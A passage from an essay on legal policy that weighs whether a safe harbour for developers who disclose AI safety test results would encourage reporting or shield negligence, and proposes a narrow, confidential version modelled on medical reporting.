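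A safe harbour would remove only the legal deterrent to disclosure. In Verrecchia's model, firms stay silent if their results fall below twice the cost of disclosing, so at a cost of 0.3 the bottom 60% stay silent. If legal exposure made up a third of that cost, removing it would reduce the silent share to 40%. Those firms would still be worried about rivals and staff time. Anonymity would also protect developers less well than it protects pilots, who number in the many thousands.

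The main objection is that a safe harbour could shield negligence. Suppose the developer with the weak poison filter reports the 80% figure to a protected body, launches without fixing the filter, and then tells the ten victims that they can't use the figure in court. A single report would have protected the developer and deprived the victims of their best evidence. Jackson and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith reporting but don't settle what would count as good faith in a case like this.

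Lawmakers could reduce this danger by following the medical example. The report to the protected body and other developers' written responses would stay out of court, but the original test results and internal emails would remain open to discovery. The developer would then be no worse off for sharing, but it would not benefit from having ignored the problem. It might still avoid testing, because the original test is what it fears most. A legal duty to test would address this better than wider immunity, which would protect careless developers along with careful ones.

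A narrow safe harbour would work better for confidential reports to rivals, regulators or a neutral body than for publication. A victim's lawyer can read a public system card and learn which internal documents to ask for, even if the card itself can't be used in court. A developer that wants to warn others quickly about an unfixed weakness might therefore report it confidentially first and publish after fixing it, when it can also show that it acted on the finding.
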